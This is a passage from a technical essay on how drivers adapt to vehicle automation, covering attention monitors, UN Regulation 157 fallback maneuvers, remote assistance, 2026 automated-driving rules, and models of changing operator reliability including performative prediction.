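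Drivers had become better at satisfying the monitor, but a manufacturer that judged it by escalations and lockouts would wrongly conclude that they had become more attentive. The researchers also conclude that because people quickly learn what a system requires, better safeguards could teach them to drive more safely. If the easiest way to avoid a warning is to watch the road, drivers may learn to do that. However, the sample was small, and nobody has shown that such training lasts for years.

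A simple calculation shows what adaptation can do to a safety argument. Suppose that drivers are inattentive 20 percent of the time when a car is new, and that the monitor detects 90 percent of this. The share of time in which a driver is inattentive and the monitor misses it is

0.20 × (1 − 0.90) = 0.02,

or 2 percent. A year later, drivers are inattentive 40 percent of the time. The monitor detects only 70 percent of this, because drivers have developed habits that it was not designed to recognize. The undetected share is now

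0.40 × (1 − 0.70) = 0.12,

or 12 percent, six times as much. The time in which the monitor detects inattention rises only from 18 to 28 percent. An engineer who looked at the car's own records would see this moderate rise and miss the larger problem, because a monitor cannot record what it fails to detect. To measure the detection rate, the manufacturer needs a separate source, such as people who review video from a sample of consenting owners after months of use.

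Detecting inattention is also only half of the task. If a warning brings the driver's attention back in time in four cases out of five, the new car's monitor leaves

0.20 × (1 − 0.90 × 0.80) = 0.056,

or 5.6 percent of the time without an attentive driver, instead of 2 percent. Even this treats every driver who is watching the road as ready to act, which 21 of the 76 drivers in Victor and colleagues' experiments were not.

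### False alarms

A more sensitive monitor would catch more inattention, but it would also warn more drivers who are paying attention. Suppose that the monitor detects 90 percent of inattention and wrongly flags 10 percent of attentive moments. For a driver who is inattentive 20 percent of the time, it raises correct alarms 18 percent of the time and false alarms 8 percent of the time, so about 3 in 10 alarms are false. For a careful driver who is inattentive only 5 percent of the time, those figures are 4.5 percent and 9.5 percent, so about two thirds of the alarms are false. The most careful drivers therefore have the most reason to ignore the alarms.

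In the Autopilot study, drivers had at least one hand on the wheel during about half of the warnings, but apparently weren't turning it enough for the sensor to detect. A camera avoids that error, but it can misclassify a glance at something relevant to driving as distraction. False alarms become more serious as the system's response gets stronger, because an unnecessary stop on a motorway can cause a crash, whereas an unnecessary icon is only a nuisance.

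One way to reduce false alarms is to consider the road as well as the driver. Looking away for 3 seconds is less dangerous on an empty, straight road than just before a bend. Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues (2020), in *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control*, tested this idea as part of a larger change, in which the person drives and the automation acts as the backup.

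### Automation as the backup

In Cabrall and colleagues' design, the driver steers and controls the speed as in an ordinary car. If an eye tracker detects that the driver is distracted, the automation takes over until the driver looks back at the road. This removes the need for anyone to supervise automation that rarely fails.

The researchers assigned 91 students to seven groups in a desktop simulator. Two groups supervised automation, four drove with different versions of the backup, and one had no automation. Everyone also did a memory task on a separate screen during the drive, which lasted less than 3 minutes. A fallen tree and a stalled motorcycle blocked the lane at different points.

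Two versions of the backup took over whenever the driver was distracted. The other two did so only if the car was also about to leave the road or hit something.

| | Distraction alone | Distraction and danger ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Time under automatic control | 56% | 17% |
| Average distance covered | 1,937 m | 2,471 m |
| Satisfaction when the display showed the backup's status, out of 10 | 3.9 | 6.3 |

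Taking the road into account avoided most of the interventions and made the backup more acceptable, without significantly increasing the time cars spent off the road.

Drivers with a backup also stayed more engaged than people supervising automation. They were visually distracted 54 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for supervisors. Supervisors did not respond to 16 of 52 obstacles, or 31 percent. In the backup groups, the driver did not notice or try to avoid the obstacle in 3 of 102 cases, or 3 percent.

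However, cars with a backup still hit 45 of the 102 obstacles, while people driving without any automation hit none of 24. The researchers attribute most of the collisions to the simulator. In 18, the software allowed the wrong party to keep control. In another 19, the driver was trying to avoid the obstacle but could not get control back from the automation. The first 18 may be ordinary faults in a prototype, but the other 19 involve a takeover problem that any real backup system would have to solve. The experiment is good evidence that people pay more attention when they are driving, but it does not show that this kind of backup prevents crashes.

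Cabrall and colleagues did not tell some of the drivers that they had a backup, reasoning that people cannot rely too much on something they are unaware of. Hiding it made no significant difference in such short drives. A backup like this would be hard to hide from an owner for a year, since the car would sometimes steer itself away from danger. Automatic emergency braking, which Regulation 171 requires in cars with driver assistance, is a more limited backup of the same kind. It rarely intervenes, so there is less need to hide it.

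## Minimal risk maneuvers when nobody takes over

A safety argument that allows for a driver who does not take over can be valid only if the car can bring itself to a safe stop. J3016 does not require every Level 3 car to be able to do this, but the UN rules for such cars do.

### The sequence in UN Regulation 157

The rules are in the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The original version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and the amended version, in force since January 2023, allows 130 km/h. The usual sequence is:

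1. The system detects a fault or a situation it cannot handle, and issues a takeover request.
2. It keeps driving. It may slow down, but it may not normally stop unless the traffic requires it. The car's displays stop showing films or games.
3. Within 4 seconds, the request becomes more insistent and includes a signal the driver can feel, such as a vibrating seat.
4. If the driver has not taken over, the car starts a minimal risk maneuver, no sooner than 10 seconds after the request began.
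5. The car turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, aiming to brake no harder than 4 m/s². The driver can still take over.
6. The system switches off, and the driver cannot use it again until they restart the car.

The 10 seconds is therefore the earliest point at which the car may begin the maneuver, not a deadline for stopping. After a severe failure, such as a loss of power or a burst tire, the car may start the maneuver immediately and brake harder. Later supplements have dealt mostly with other matters. One, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025), restricts ordinary lane changes to roads where the car can assess the speed of approaching vehicles.

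The car also doesn't wait for the driver when a collision is imminent. If braking at less than 5 m/s² would not prevent the collision, the system must carry out an emergency maneuver, with full braking if necessary. For a slower vehicle that cuts in, the regulation sets a specific test. The car must avoid the collision if the cut-in was visible for at least 0.72 seconds and the time to collision is more than

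*v* / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where *v* is the closing speed in meters per second. The first term is the time to collision that leaves just enough room to remove the closing speed by braking at 6 m/s², and the second allows for a delay before the brakes act. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the limit is 1.18 seconds. Drivers take an average of about 2.7 seconds to resume control, so few of them could help. If a vehicle cuts in closer than this, the regulation accepts that the car may crash, but the system must not switch itself off.

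### Distance covered before the car stops

A car braking at a constant rate *a* from speed *v* takes *v*/*a* seconds and *v*²/(2*a*) meters to stop. Suppose that it keeps its speed during a 10-second request and then brakes at 4 m/s²:

| | From 60 km/h | From 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Distance during the request | 167 m | 361 m |
| Braking time | 4.2 s | 9.0 s |
| Braking distance | 35 m | 163 m |
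| Total time | 14.2 s | 19.0 s |
| Total distance | 201 m | 524 m |

When the system knows about a limit in advance, such as a motorway exit, it must issue the takeover request early enough for the car to stop before reaching it, which is easy with a map. At 130 km/h, that means at least 524 meters before the exit, or 687 meters if the car brakes more gently, at 2 m/s².

For an unplanned event, the system has to issue the request as soon as it detects the problem, which may be too late. If a car traveling at 130 km/h detects that the lane markings end 150 meters ahead, it will pass that point after about 4 seconds and need another 374 meters to stop. Slowing down during the request would shorten this distance, but the car would still need another way to stay in its lane, such as a map or the position of the crash barrier.

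If the driver falls asleep, the car may keep moving for longer. The system may treat a driver as available for up to 30 seconds after the last signs of activity, then give a warning for up to 15 seconds before it issues the request. With the 10-second request and the 9-second stop, the total is 64 seconds, in which a car initially traveling at 130 km/h covers more than 2 kilometers. This delay is harmless if the automation is working properly, but if the automation reaches a limit during that time, part of the time for a safe response has already passed.

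### Stopping in the lane, on the shoulder or not at all

The regulation requires the car to stop wherever the risk is lowest under the circumstances, which may be its own lane. Stopping elsewhere needs more equipment to survive the fault:

| Fallback | Sensing | Steering and braking | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | Enough to follow the lane and see obstacles ahead | A backup for each that works until the car stops | A second supply that lasts for the stop |
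| Stop on the shoulder | Views to the side and rear as well, and a way to tell whether the shoulder is free | Backups that can also make lane changes | A second supply that lasts for a longer maneuver |
| Keep driving with reduced performance | Enough for normal traffic at lower speed | Backups that can handle bends, junctions and traffic | A second supply that lasts for minutes |

Stopping in the lane is the simplest option, but it relies on the drivers behind to react safely. If a lane carries 1,200 vehicles an hour and the stopped car stays there for 10 minutes, 200 drivers have to notice it and brake or change lanes. Even if each has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, each stop has about a 0.2 percent chance of causing a crash. The risk is lower in a traffic jam because the drivers behind are already moving slowly, which may be why the regulation requires cars that drive faster than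 60 km/h to be able to change lanes during the maneuver.

Lane changes become harder as the car slows. The United Nations rules limit how sharply the car may make an approaching vehicle brake. In one of the cases they define, a move into a slower lane, the approaching driver starts to brake 0.4 seconds after the car crosses the line, brakes no harder than 3.7 m/s² and ends up at least half a second behind. The clear distance the car needs behind it is then

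0.4 × Δ*v* + Δ*v*² / (2 × 3.7) + 0.5 × *v*,

where *v* is the car's speed and Δ*v* is how much faster the other vehicle is going. If the car sees nothing behind, it must assume that a vehicle is approaching from just beyond the range of its sensors, which on a road with a 130 km/h limit means a vehicle at 160 km/h. The car needs 31 meters of clear road at 130 km/h, 87 meters at 80 km/h, and 169 meters at 40 km/h. If its rear sensors can see only 100 meters, it may therefore brake until it can no longer legally leave its lane.

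The formula is also a small operator model, because it predicts how another driver will respond. A driver in the next lane who is looking at a phone may not brake in time.

### Assumptions that replace the driver

A minimal risk maneuver works only if the system detects the fault, keeps enough capability to finish the maneuver, and reaches a place where stopping is safe. Suppose that it detects 99 percent of dangerous faults, keeps enough capability in 99 percent of those cases, and finds a safe place in 90 percent of the remaining ones. It then succeeds in

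0.99 × 0.99 × 0.90 = 0.88,

or about 88 percent of cases. Perfect detection and hardware would raise this to only 90 percent, so the engineers would do better to look for safer places to stop.

The detection assumption matters most for silent failures. If the camera software classifies a tar seam as a lane marking with high confidence, the system issues no request and starts no maneuver. The United Nations text requires continuous self-checks, but a check for broken parts may miss errors from a camera that is working normally. The capability assumption fails when a single cause disables both the main system and its backup, as heavy spray can do by obscuring two cameras at once, however reliable each one is.

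Engineers can test these assumptions in ways that are impossible with a driver. If the car stops safely after each of about 3,000 independent injected faults, they can be 95 percent confident that its success rate is at least 99.9 percent. Neither repeated faults nor the time between them changes how the software responds. However, 3,000 runs on the same stretch of simulated road would provide little evidence about other roads, and a software update could invalidate the results.

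A driver woken by alarms may also disrupt a working maneuver by grabbing the wheel and turning it sharply. Regulation 157 requires the system to account for the driver's attentiveness when setting the force needed to override its steering, but a strong enough pull will still override it.

### A rating for automatic fallback

ISO 26262 has no rating for how well a car rescues itself. In 2026, a group that included three engineers from Torc Robotics, a self-driving truck company owned by Daimler Truck, proposed one for Level 4 and 5 vehicles. Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, define "transferability" as a vehicle's ability to switch to a fallback safely and reach a minimal-risk condition before the fault causes harm. They divide it into four classes:

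| Class | Fallback | Typical stopping place |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Fully redundant, with no interruption | Consistently reaches a minimal-risk location |
| T1 | Reliable, with reduced performance | Shoulder or other safe area |
| T2 | Partial or uncertain | In the lane |
| T3 | None defined or achievable | Unsafe or undefined |

A company can claim a class for a vehicle only for specified driving conditions, a specified kind of fault and a specified amount of available time. It also has to record how long the vehicle took to detect the fault, start the fallback and stop, and where it stopped. The class depends on the lower confidence limit of the success rate, so a perfect record from a handful of tests isn't enough.

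The proposal also compares the class that the design should achieve with the class that tests support in a particular scene. Suppose a truck's architecture is T1 because the truck can normally reach the shoulder. In roadworks where barriers close the shoulder, the truck can only stop in its lane, which is T2. The gap is 2 − 1 = 1, so the company has to qualify its claim, do more tests or keep the truck off such roads. If dust also prevents the truck from following its lane, the class may fall to T3. The gap is then 2, and the claim is invalid there unless the company changes the design or the permitted conditions.

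Shinde and colleagues combine transferability with a second rating of how well other road users can anticipate the vehicle's behavior. If road users cannot anticipate it reliably, the controllability class worsens by one or two levels. A T1 truck that brakes in ways other drivers find confusing could therefore be rated C2 or C3.

The combined class is meant only to supplement the standard's own rating, but it would inform that rating and so could lower the ASIL. The proposal therefore generally prohibits counting the same fallback twice. If a company uses the shoulder stop to lower a hazard from ASIL D to ASIL B, it cannot also cite the shoulder stop as the safety measure that satisfies ASIL B. Without this rule, a fallback could reduce the amount of engineering that goes into making it reliable.

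The classes have no fixed numerical thresholds, and Shinde and colleagues describe their rule for combining the two ratings as illustrative. The record of the gap seems more useful than the combined score because it shows exactly where the vehicle can't do what it was designed to do.

### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 meters), causing further serious injuries.

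A technical review for Cruise by the engineering firm Exponent found that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. Clearing the lane would usually be sensible after a minor side impact. Cruise filed a recall notice with NHTSA the following month, covering 950 vehicles, and acknowledged in it that its software could make a car pull over when it should stay where it is.

The taxi could still brake, steer and pull over. It detected a collision but not the person underneath. A rating based only on the intended stopping place would have favored pulling over, which is why the definition by Shinde and colleagues excludes any fallback that creates new hazards. A rule to stay still after any collision that might involve a person would have prevented the dragging, but it would leave more cars blocking the road.

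### Remote assistance

A driverless taxi has no fallback-ready user, but the company running it may employ remote assistants. They look at images from the car and answer questions, such as whether a road is closed, while the car usually keeps control of the steering and brakes.

A slow response from the remote assistant causes only a delay if the car can wait safely, but if the car has stopped on a railway crossing or in front of an ambulance, the safety argument again depends on a person responding in time. The assistant may also have a poor view of the scene, approve the wrong path, or lose the connection. A failure that the car does not detect is even harder to catch from a control room, because the car does not request help.

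Assistants also serve many cars, which may all need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, traffic lights went dark, and some Waymo taxis sent staff requests to confirm that it was safe to proceed. Waymo later said that the surge of requests created a backlog and that the delays added to congestion.

Suppose that 10 assistants serve 1,000 taxis and that each request takes 30 seconds, so the assistants can answer 20 a minute. If each taxi normally asks for help once every 100 minutes, the assistants receive 10 requests a minute and can keep up. If a power cut makes each taxi ask once every 10 minutes, they receive 100 a minute, and the queue grows by about 80 a minute at first. Once 300 taxis are waiting, the last one waits 15 minutes. An operator that measured response times only on ordinary days would badly underestimate this delay.

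### Rules and products in late 2026

On June 24, 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted rules for automated driving systems in general. They take two forms, UN Regulation 185 and a parallel global technical regulation, because countries belong to different treaties. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report, quotes a UN official who expects the rules to take effect in January 2027. *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), from the Emirati news agency WAM, says they take effect about a month after the vote. The January date fits better with the roughly six months that new regulations usually need to take effect under the older treaty.

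These rules depend less on fixed tests than Regulation 157 does. They rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring after release, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. Fallback remained under discussion until shortly before the vote. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarizes a May proposal that added "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" and a deceleration of 4 m/s² to a table in the global version. Guidance on interpreting the rules was still in draft before the September meeting, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

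Manufacturers will also be able to use the new regulation for lane keeping systems that need a fallback-ready user, although news reports describe it as covering fully autonomous vehicles. Under a supplement proposed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), Regulation 157 would no longer apply to a system approved under the new regulation.

China has gone further on where a car must stop. Its mandatory standard requires Level 3 cars to be able to change lanes during the maneuver and aim for the roadside, according to a GlobalAutoRegs summary of the standard, published in July 2026. They may stop in their lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. The standard applies to new models from July 2027 and to all models a year later. In June 2026, the industry ministry promised stronger requirements for user training, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation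 for automated driving systems* (2026).

In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates the role of "user-in-charge" for the person who may have to take over. The Act protects this person from prosecution for how the car drives itself, but the protection ends when the time allowed for a takeover runs out, even if the person has not responded. A sleeping user can therefore become legally responsible for a car that only the automation can control. The car still needs a safe way to stop, because making the user legally responsible does not ensure that anybody will steer. In 2025, the government said it planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

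Few private buyers can choose a Level 3 car. Germany approved Mercedes-Benz's system for speeds up to 95 km/h in December 2024, but by April 2026, according to S&P Global, both Mercedes and BMW seemed to be retreating from Level 3. China approved two Level 3 models in December 2025, initially for use by designated operators on specified roads. One can drive itself at up to 80 km/h, and the other at up to 50 km/h in traffic jams. A car braking at 4 m/s² from 50 km/h stops in 24 meters.

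## Calculating safety when operator reliability depends on the automation

Some cars can now stop safely without help, but most safety arguments still contain a number for the operator's reliability. Engineers usually measure this reliability before release and then treat it as fixed while they improve the machine. If people adapt to the machine, the engineers have to calculate the reliability of the operator and the machine together.

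### A true theorem with a false premise

In the lane-keeping proof, a car that loses the lane markings stays in its lane if the driver steers within 2 seconds. The proof has this form:

for every driver behavior *o* in the set *O*, car *M* together with *o* satisfies the specification *S*.

Here *O* is the set of driver behaviors in which the driver steers within 2 seconds. To conclude that customers' cars satisfy *S*, engineers also need the premise that customers' behavior is in *O*. Their evidence is usually a test in which volunteers steered in time. The argument requires *o*(*M*), people's behavior after a year with the car, to be in *O*, but the test covers only people who have never used *M* long-term.

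Selling the car can therefore make the second premise false, and rechecking the proof will not reveal the error. Drivers may well pay less attention as the software improves, so the error can grow with each upgrade, unlike an ordinary modeling error such as overestimating the tires' grip.

### When fewer demands reduce harm

The formula *h* = *d* × *p* treats the operator's failure probability as a constant. To let it vary, write *r* for the rate of demands and *q*(*r*) for the probability that the operator fails a demand when demands arrive at that rate:

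*h*(*r*) = *r* × *q*(*r*).

The slope of this function is

*h*′ = *q* + *r* × *q*′ = *q* × (1 + *E*), where *E* = *r* × *q*′ / *q*.

*E* is the elasticity of *q* with respect to *r*, roughly the percentage change in *q* when *r* rises by 1 percent. If *E* is −0.5, a 1 percent fall in demands raises the failure probability by about 0.5 percent. Fewer demands reduce harm only if *E* is above −1. At −1, the rise in failure probability cancels the benefit of fewer demands, and below −1, better automation causes more harm.

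Suppose a chemical plant's operator must take over from the controller 10 times a year. She fails one time in 20 (*q* = 0.05), and each failure spoils a batch, so the plant loses 0.5 batches a year. With a new controller, she must take over only once a year. An engineer who leaves *q* at 0.05 predicts a loss of 0.05 batches a year, a 90 percent reduction. But if the operator checks less and is out of practice, *q* might rise to 0.30. The plant would then lose 0.3 batches a year, a reduction of only 40 percent.

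The table shows the result of the same tenfold cut in demands for different elasticities. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Average elasticity | *q* after the upgrade | Batches lost per year | Change in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −90% |
| −0.5 | 0.16 | 0.16 | −68% |
| −0.78 | 0.30 | 0.30 | −40% |
| −1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | None |
| −1.2 | 0.79 | 0.79 | +58% |

For a change this large, the average elasticity is the change in the logarithm of *q* divided by the change in the logarithm of *r*. In the example, it is ln(0.30/0.05) / ln(1/10) = −0.78. The square-root checking rule implies an elasticity of −0.5 for an operator who always checks at the optimal interval. The elasticity can fall below −1 if a driver stops watching altogether once failures become rare.

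A higher *q* does not by itself prove that the operator has changed. Suppose that nine of the ten yearly demands were easy, with a failure probability of about 0.022 each, and the tenth was hard, with a probability of 0.30. The old loss is again 0.5 batches a year. If the new controller handles the nine easy demands, *q* rises from 0.05 to 0.30 even though the operator is as good as before.

To tell the two explanations apart, engineers have to compare failures on the same kind of demand before and after the upgrade. Further automation will keep reducing harm if only the mix of demands has changed, but it might not if the operator has adapted.

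### No credit and worst-case bounds

Engineers can replace the fixed operator with a different assumption. For the new controller in the example, where the operator really fails 30 percent of demands, the predictions would be:

| Assumption about the operator | Predicted batches lost per year | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fails 5 percent of demands, as before | 0.05 | Tests with the old controller |
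| Fails every demand | 1 | How often the new controller needs help |
| Fails at most 40 percent of demands | At most 0.4 | Tests of people used to the new controller |
| Becomes less cautious between demands | 0.3 | How quickly caution fades |

If the engineers assume that the operator fails every demand, the predicted harm equals *r*. They then cannot show that the new controller is an improvement, because the plant used to lose only 0.5 batches a year. To show that, they would have to cut demands more than twentyfold, to below one every two years. Harm would then be lower than before however badly she performed, since *q* cannot exceed 1.

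The evidence concerns only the machine, but it can take decades to collect. To show with 95 percent confidence that a car needs its driver to intervene less than once in 10 million hours, a company has to record about 30 million hours without any such demand. With 1,000 cars that each run 400 hours a year, that takes 75 years. If the company may assume that drivers handle 95 percent of demands, it only has to show less than one demand per 500,000 hours, which takes less than four years.

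A safety calculation that gives the operator no credit for successful takeovers can still be too optimistic, because it treats the operator as absent. Engineers also have to include the harm from unnecessary interventions, such as a driver waking up and grabbing the wheel.

An upper bound on *q* is enough for partial credit. To claim that the new controller at least halves the plant's losses, engineers need to show that *q* is no more than 0.25. If 11 randomly chosen operators all succeeded, that would support this bound at 95 percent confidence. But even if *q* is actually 0.10, all 11 will succeed only 31 percent of the time, so a useful test would need more people and allow for some failures. The operators would also have to work with the new controller for months before the test, because otherwise the bound would apply to people who still have the habits they formed with the old one.

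### Models of people in guaranteed safe AI

In their work on "guaranteed safe AI" (AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees), Dalrymple and colleagues represent people by a set of possible behaviors, which is similar to putting a bound on the operator. Their approach also lets engineers combine detailed models of the machine with much looser models of the people around it.

Their definition also requires the world model to cover all future effects of the AI system that are relevant to the specification, and to overestimate the range of possibilities where feasible. A driver's growing trust is one of these effects. The model therefore has to describe how drivers will behave after using the deployed system for some time. A model that leaves this out does not meet the definition, even if it fits past data perfectly. Dalrymple and colleagues add in a footnote that the use of powerful AI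 is likely to create unprecedented situations, so designers should assume that conditions will shift.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that such guarantees are possible in the near term, because proofs apply to symbols, not the physical world. His example is the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers verified that its software was free of certain internal faults, but they proved nothing about the landing. According to an analysis he cites, software accounts for only about 20 percent of the risk that a Mars mission fails. He argues that the most serious AI threats involve people, so a strong guarantee would require precise models of "human bodies and minds".

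Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that the model can be imprecise as long as it is a sound overapproximation, meaning that it never rules out something that can happen. For example, a model can correctly put a temperature below 50 degrees without predicting the exact value. One commenter on the reply called it "risible" to claim that useful overapproximations are feasible, and another asked how anyone would construct one for human psychology.

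Both sides have a point about takeovers. A set of assumed driver behaviors that includes "does nothing" is sound but gives the driver no credit for taking over, and engineers cannot determine from the mathematics how far they can safely narrow the set.

Proving a narrower claim can sometimes avoid the problem. A commenter on Dickson's essay objected that researchers had proposed something less ambitious than what he attacked, including tasks such as building a DNA synthesizer that cannot produce certain pathogens. A carmaker could similarly prove that the automation keeps steering until the driver holds the wheel firmly. That proof would require a model of the driver's hands and the sensor, but not of the driver's attention. It would not show that the driver steers well afterwards.

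When a guarantee holds only for drivers who respond within 2 seconds, a runtime monitor can check whether they do. The commenter who dismissed overapproximations also wrote that monitoring a system during use would be pointless if its designers really had a guarantee, but that is true only if the guarantee is unconditional.

### Trust and skill as changing states

Unlike a bound, a model of how the operator changes can predict *q* for a new demand rate. In the simplest version, the plant's operator is either cautious or relaxed. Every demand makes her cautious, and her caution then wears off at random, at an average rate μ. She handles every demand when cautious and fails a fraction *b* of them when relaxed.

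After each demand, either the next demand comes first or her caution wears off first. If both happen at random at constant rates, her caution has worn off before the next demand with probability μ/(*r* + μ), so

*q*(*r*) = *b* × μ / (*r* + μ).

The values *b* = 0.675 and μ = 0.8 per year, which mean that caution lasts 15 months on average, reproduce the earlier example:

| Demands per year | *q* | Batches lost per year |
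|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.06 |

The first tenfold improvement reduces losses by 40 percent. The second reduces them by 80 percent, because by then the operator is usually relaxed and has less caution to lose. The elasticity in this model is −*r*/(*r* + μ), which is always above −1, so every improvement reduces harm. Engineers could add a second state for manual skill, which requires practice to maintain, and analyze the extended model with probabilistic model checking.

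To measure *b* and μ, researchers would have to follow the same people for months and test them at different times after a failure. The simulator experiment by Correa-Jullian and colleagues was too short for this, but it showed that trust has several parts that can change separately. Participants' agreement fell clearly on eight of the 12 statements, including whether they would trust the automation's decisions, but their preference for keeping manual control on every occasion did not change significantly. They rated their trust at 4.66 out of 7 after failures with a warning and 3.90 after failures without one.

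Correa-Jullian and colleagues want risk models to represent how trust changes with experience. They have not yet linked trust ratings to reaction times or crashes, so the ratings cannot provide the failure probabilities these models need. An operator may also report lower trust and still look at a phone.

The other danger is extrapolation, because data from the first two controllers cannot show which model is right about the third. A constant elasticity of −0.78 fits the first two rows of the table as well as the caution model does, but for the third row it puts *q* at its maximum of 1 and the loss at 0.1 batches a year, two thirds higher than the caution model's figure.

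### Indicators that withdraw a claim

Since no test before release can include years of use, a manufacturer can release the system in stages and decide in advance which results would end the rollout. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, provides a formal tool for this called a safety performance indicator, which is a measurement with a threshold, tied to one claim in the safety argument. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the manufacturer has to respond.

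Suppose a carmaker claims that drivers miss no more than 10 percent of takeover requests. It first sells the car to a small group, then a year later tests 200 owners with one surprise request each. The company withdraws the claim if 30 or more owners miss the request. If the true miss rate is 10 percent, the company has only about a 2 percent chance of withdrawing the claim by mistake. A true rate of 30 percent would almost certainly lead to withdrawal, but a rate of 15 percent would do so only about half the time.

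Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, argue that before a company relies on these indicators, it must show that it has chosen enough of them, can collect and analyze the data in time, and has an effective response ready. The response can range from lowering the permitted speed or excluding certain roads to grounding the whole fleet.

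An indicator can also miss a false claim. A count of missed takeover requests, for example, does not capture silent failures. Ratiu and colleagues therefore propose indicators that monitor other indicators, such as one that would raise an alarm if an accident happened although no lower-level indicator had crossed its threshold.

UL 4600 distinguishes lagging indicators, such as crashes, from leading ones, which give warning before serious harm occurs. It does not allow companies to rely on lagging indicators alone. This rule is especially important for operator reliability, because crashes become less informative as the automation improves. A fleet of 10,000 cars that each face 0.1 demands a year provides 1,000 observations of drivers a year. If an upgrade cuts demands a hundredfold, the fleet provides only 10. A rise in *q* from 0.05 to 0.30 then increases expected failures from 0.5 to 3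 a year, and the company might need two or three years to notice.

Test takeover requests provide more data, but they also change drivers' behavior by teaching them that requests happen. If the carmaker sends a request every month during the trial, it would have to keep doing so after the full release for the trial results to apply to the system it sells.

Ratiu and colleagues also warn that a response may come too late or not work. Withdrawing a claim does not protect a driver who is looking at a phone, so the response has to reduce the need for the driver's attention, for example by keeping the automation off fast roads.

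Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a stricter arrangement, in which an AI system runs for a fixed period and then shuts down or enters a safe mode unless it has passed verification again. A company that collects no evidence would then lose permission to operate, whereas an indicator leaves a claim in force until evidence counts against it. An expiry date therefore seems better suited to an assumption that weakens with time.

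### When repeated estimates settle

Each time a company measures its drivers and adjusts the system, the drivers may adjust again. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) analyzes this kind of loop for statistical models and defines a prediction as performative if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

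Takeover times can behave the same way, because drivers who get more time use some of it. Suppose engineers estimate the mean takeover time as θ seconds and set the time budget to θ + 6 seconds. Drivers then take 2 + 0.25θ seconds on average. If the engineers start with an estimate of 2 seconds, drivers take 2.5. The engineers raise the estimate to 2.5, and drivers take 2.63. The next result is 2.66, and the estimates approach 2.67, where the mean takeover time equals the estimate. Perdomo and colleagues call such an estimate performatively stable.

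They prove that repeated estimation converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β.

The sensitivity ε, which is 0.25 in the example, limits how far the distribution of outcomes can shift for each unit of change in the estimate. The other two numbers describe the loss, the penalty that the engineers minimize when they choose an estimate. Strong convexity, γ, is the least sharply the loss can curve upward around the best estimate. Joint smoothness, β, is the most quickly the slope of the loss can change when the estimate or the data change. For squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the estimates settle if ε is below 1. If each extra second in the estimate made drivers more than a second slower, the estimates would keep growing.

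Convergence can fail if any one of these conditions does not hold, as the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) also notes. Sudden changes in policy can cause such a failure. Suppose drivers miss 5 percent of takeover requests with strict attention reminders and 20 percent with relaxed ones. If a carmaker relaxes the reminders whenever it estimates that drivers miss fewer than 10 percent, and tightens them otherwise, its estimates will alternate between 5 and 20 percent forever. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example with no stable point. The carmaker could avoid the alternation by adjusting the reminders gradually.

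The system may be unsafe even if the estimates settle. A stable estimate is accurate for the behavior it produces, but that behavior can include operators failing 30 percent of demands. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish the stable point from the optimal point, which has the lowest loss once people have responded. Under certain conditions the two are close together, especially when ε is small. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes cases in which ε is between half the limit and the limit itself, so repeated estimation converges, but to the point with the highest loss. Safety engineers should therefore compare the settled harm rate with their target instead of treating convergence as success.

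The theorem also assumes that the same model produces the same behavior whenever the company deploys it. Drivers violate this assumption because they behave differently in their first week with the software than in their fiftieth. Engineers could approximately satisfy it by waiting for habits to form before each measurement, but each round might then take a year. With squared error and a sensitivity of 0.25, two rounds reduce the error in the estimate sixteenfold, but with a sensitivity of 0.9, even a tenfold reduction takes 22 rounds, which at a year each is longer than most cars last.

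A company that cannot wait could plan for some error. The method in *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (2026) chooses the model with the best worst-case performance across all distributions close to the one the last deployment produced. Under its assumptions, the process converges to the neighborhood of a stable point. For drivers, this would leave a margin for adaptation between measurements, but engineers would still need data on how quickly drivers change to set its width.
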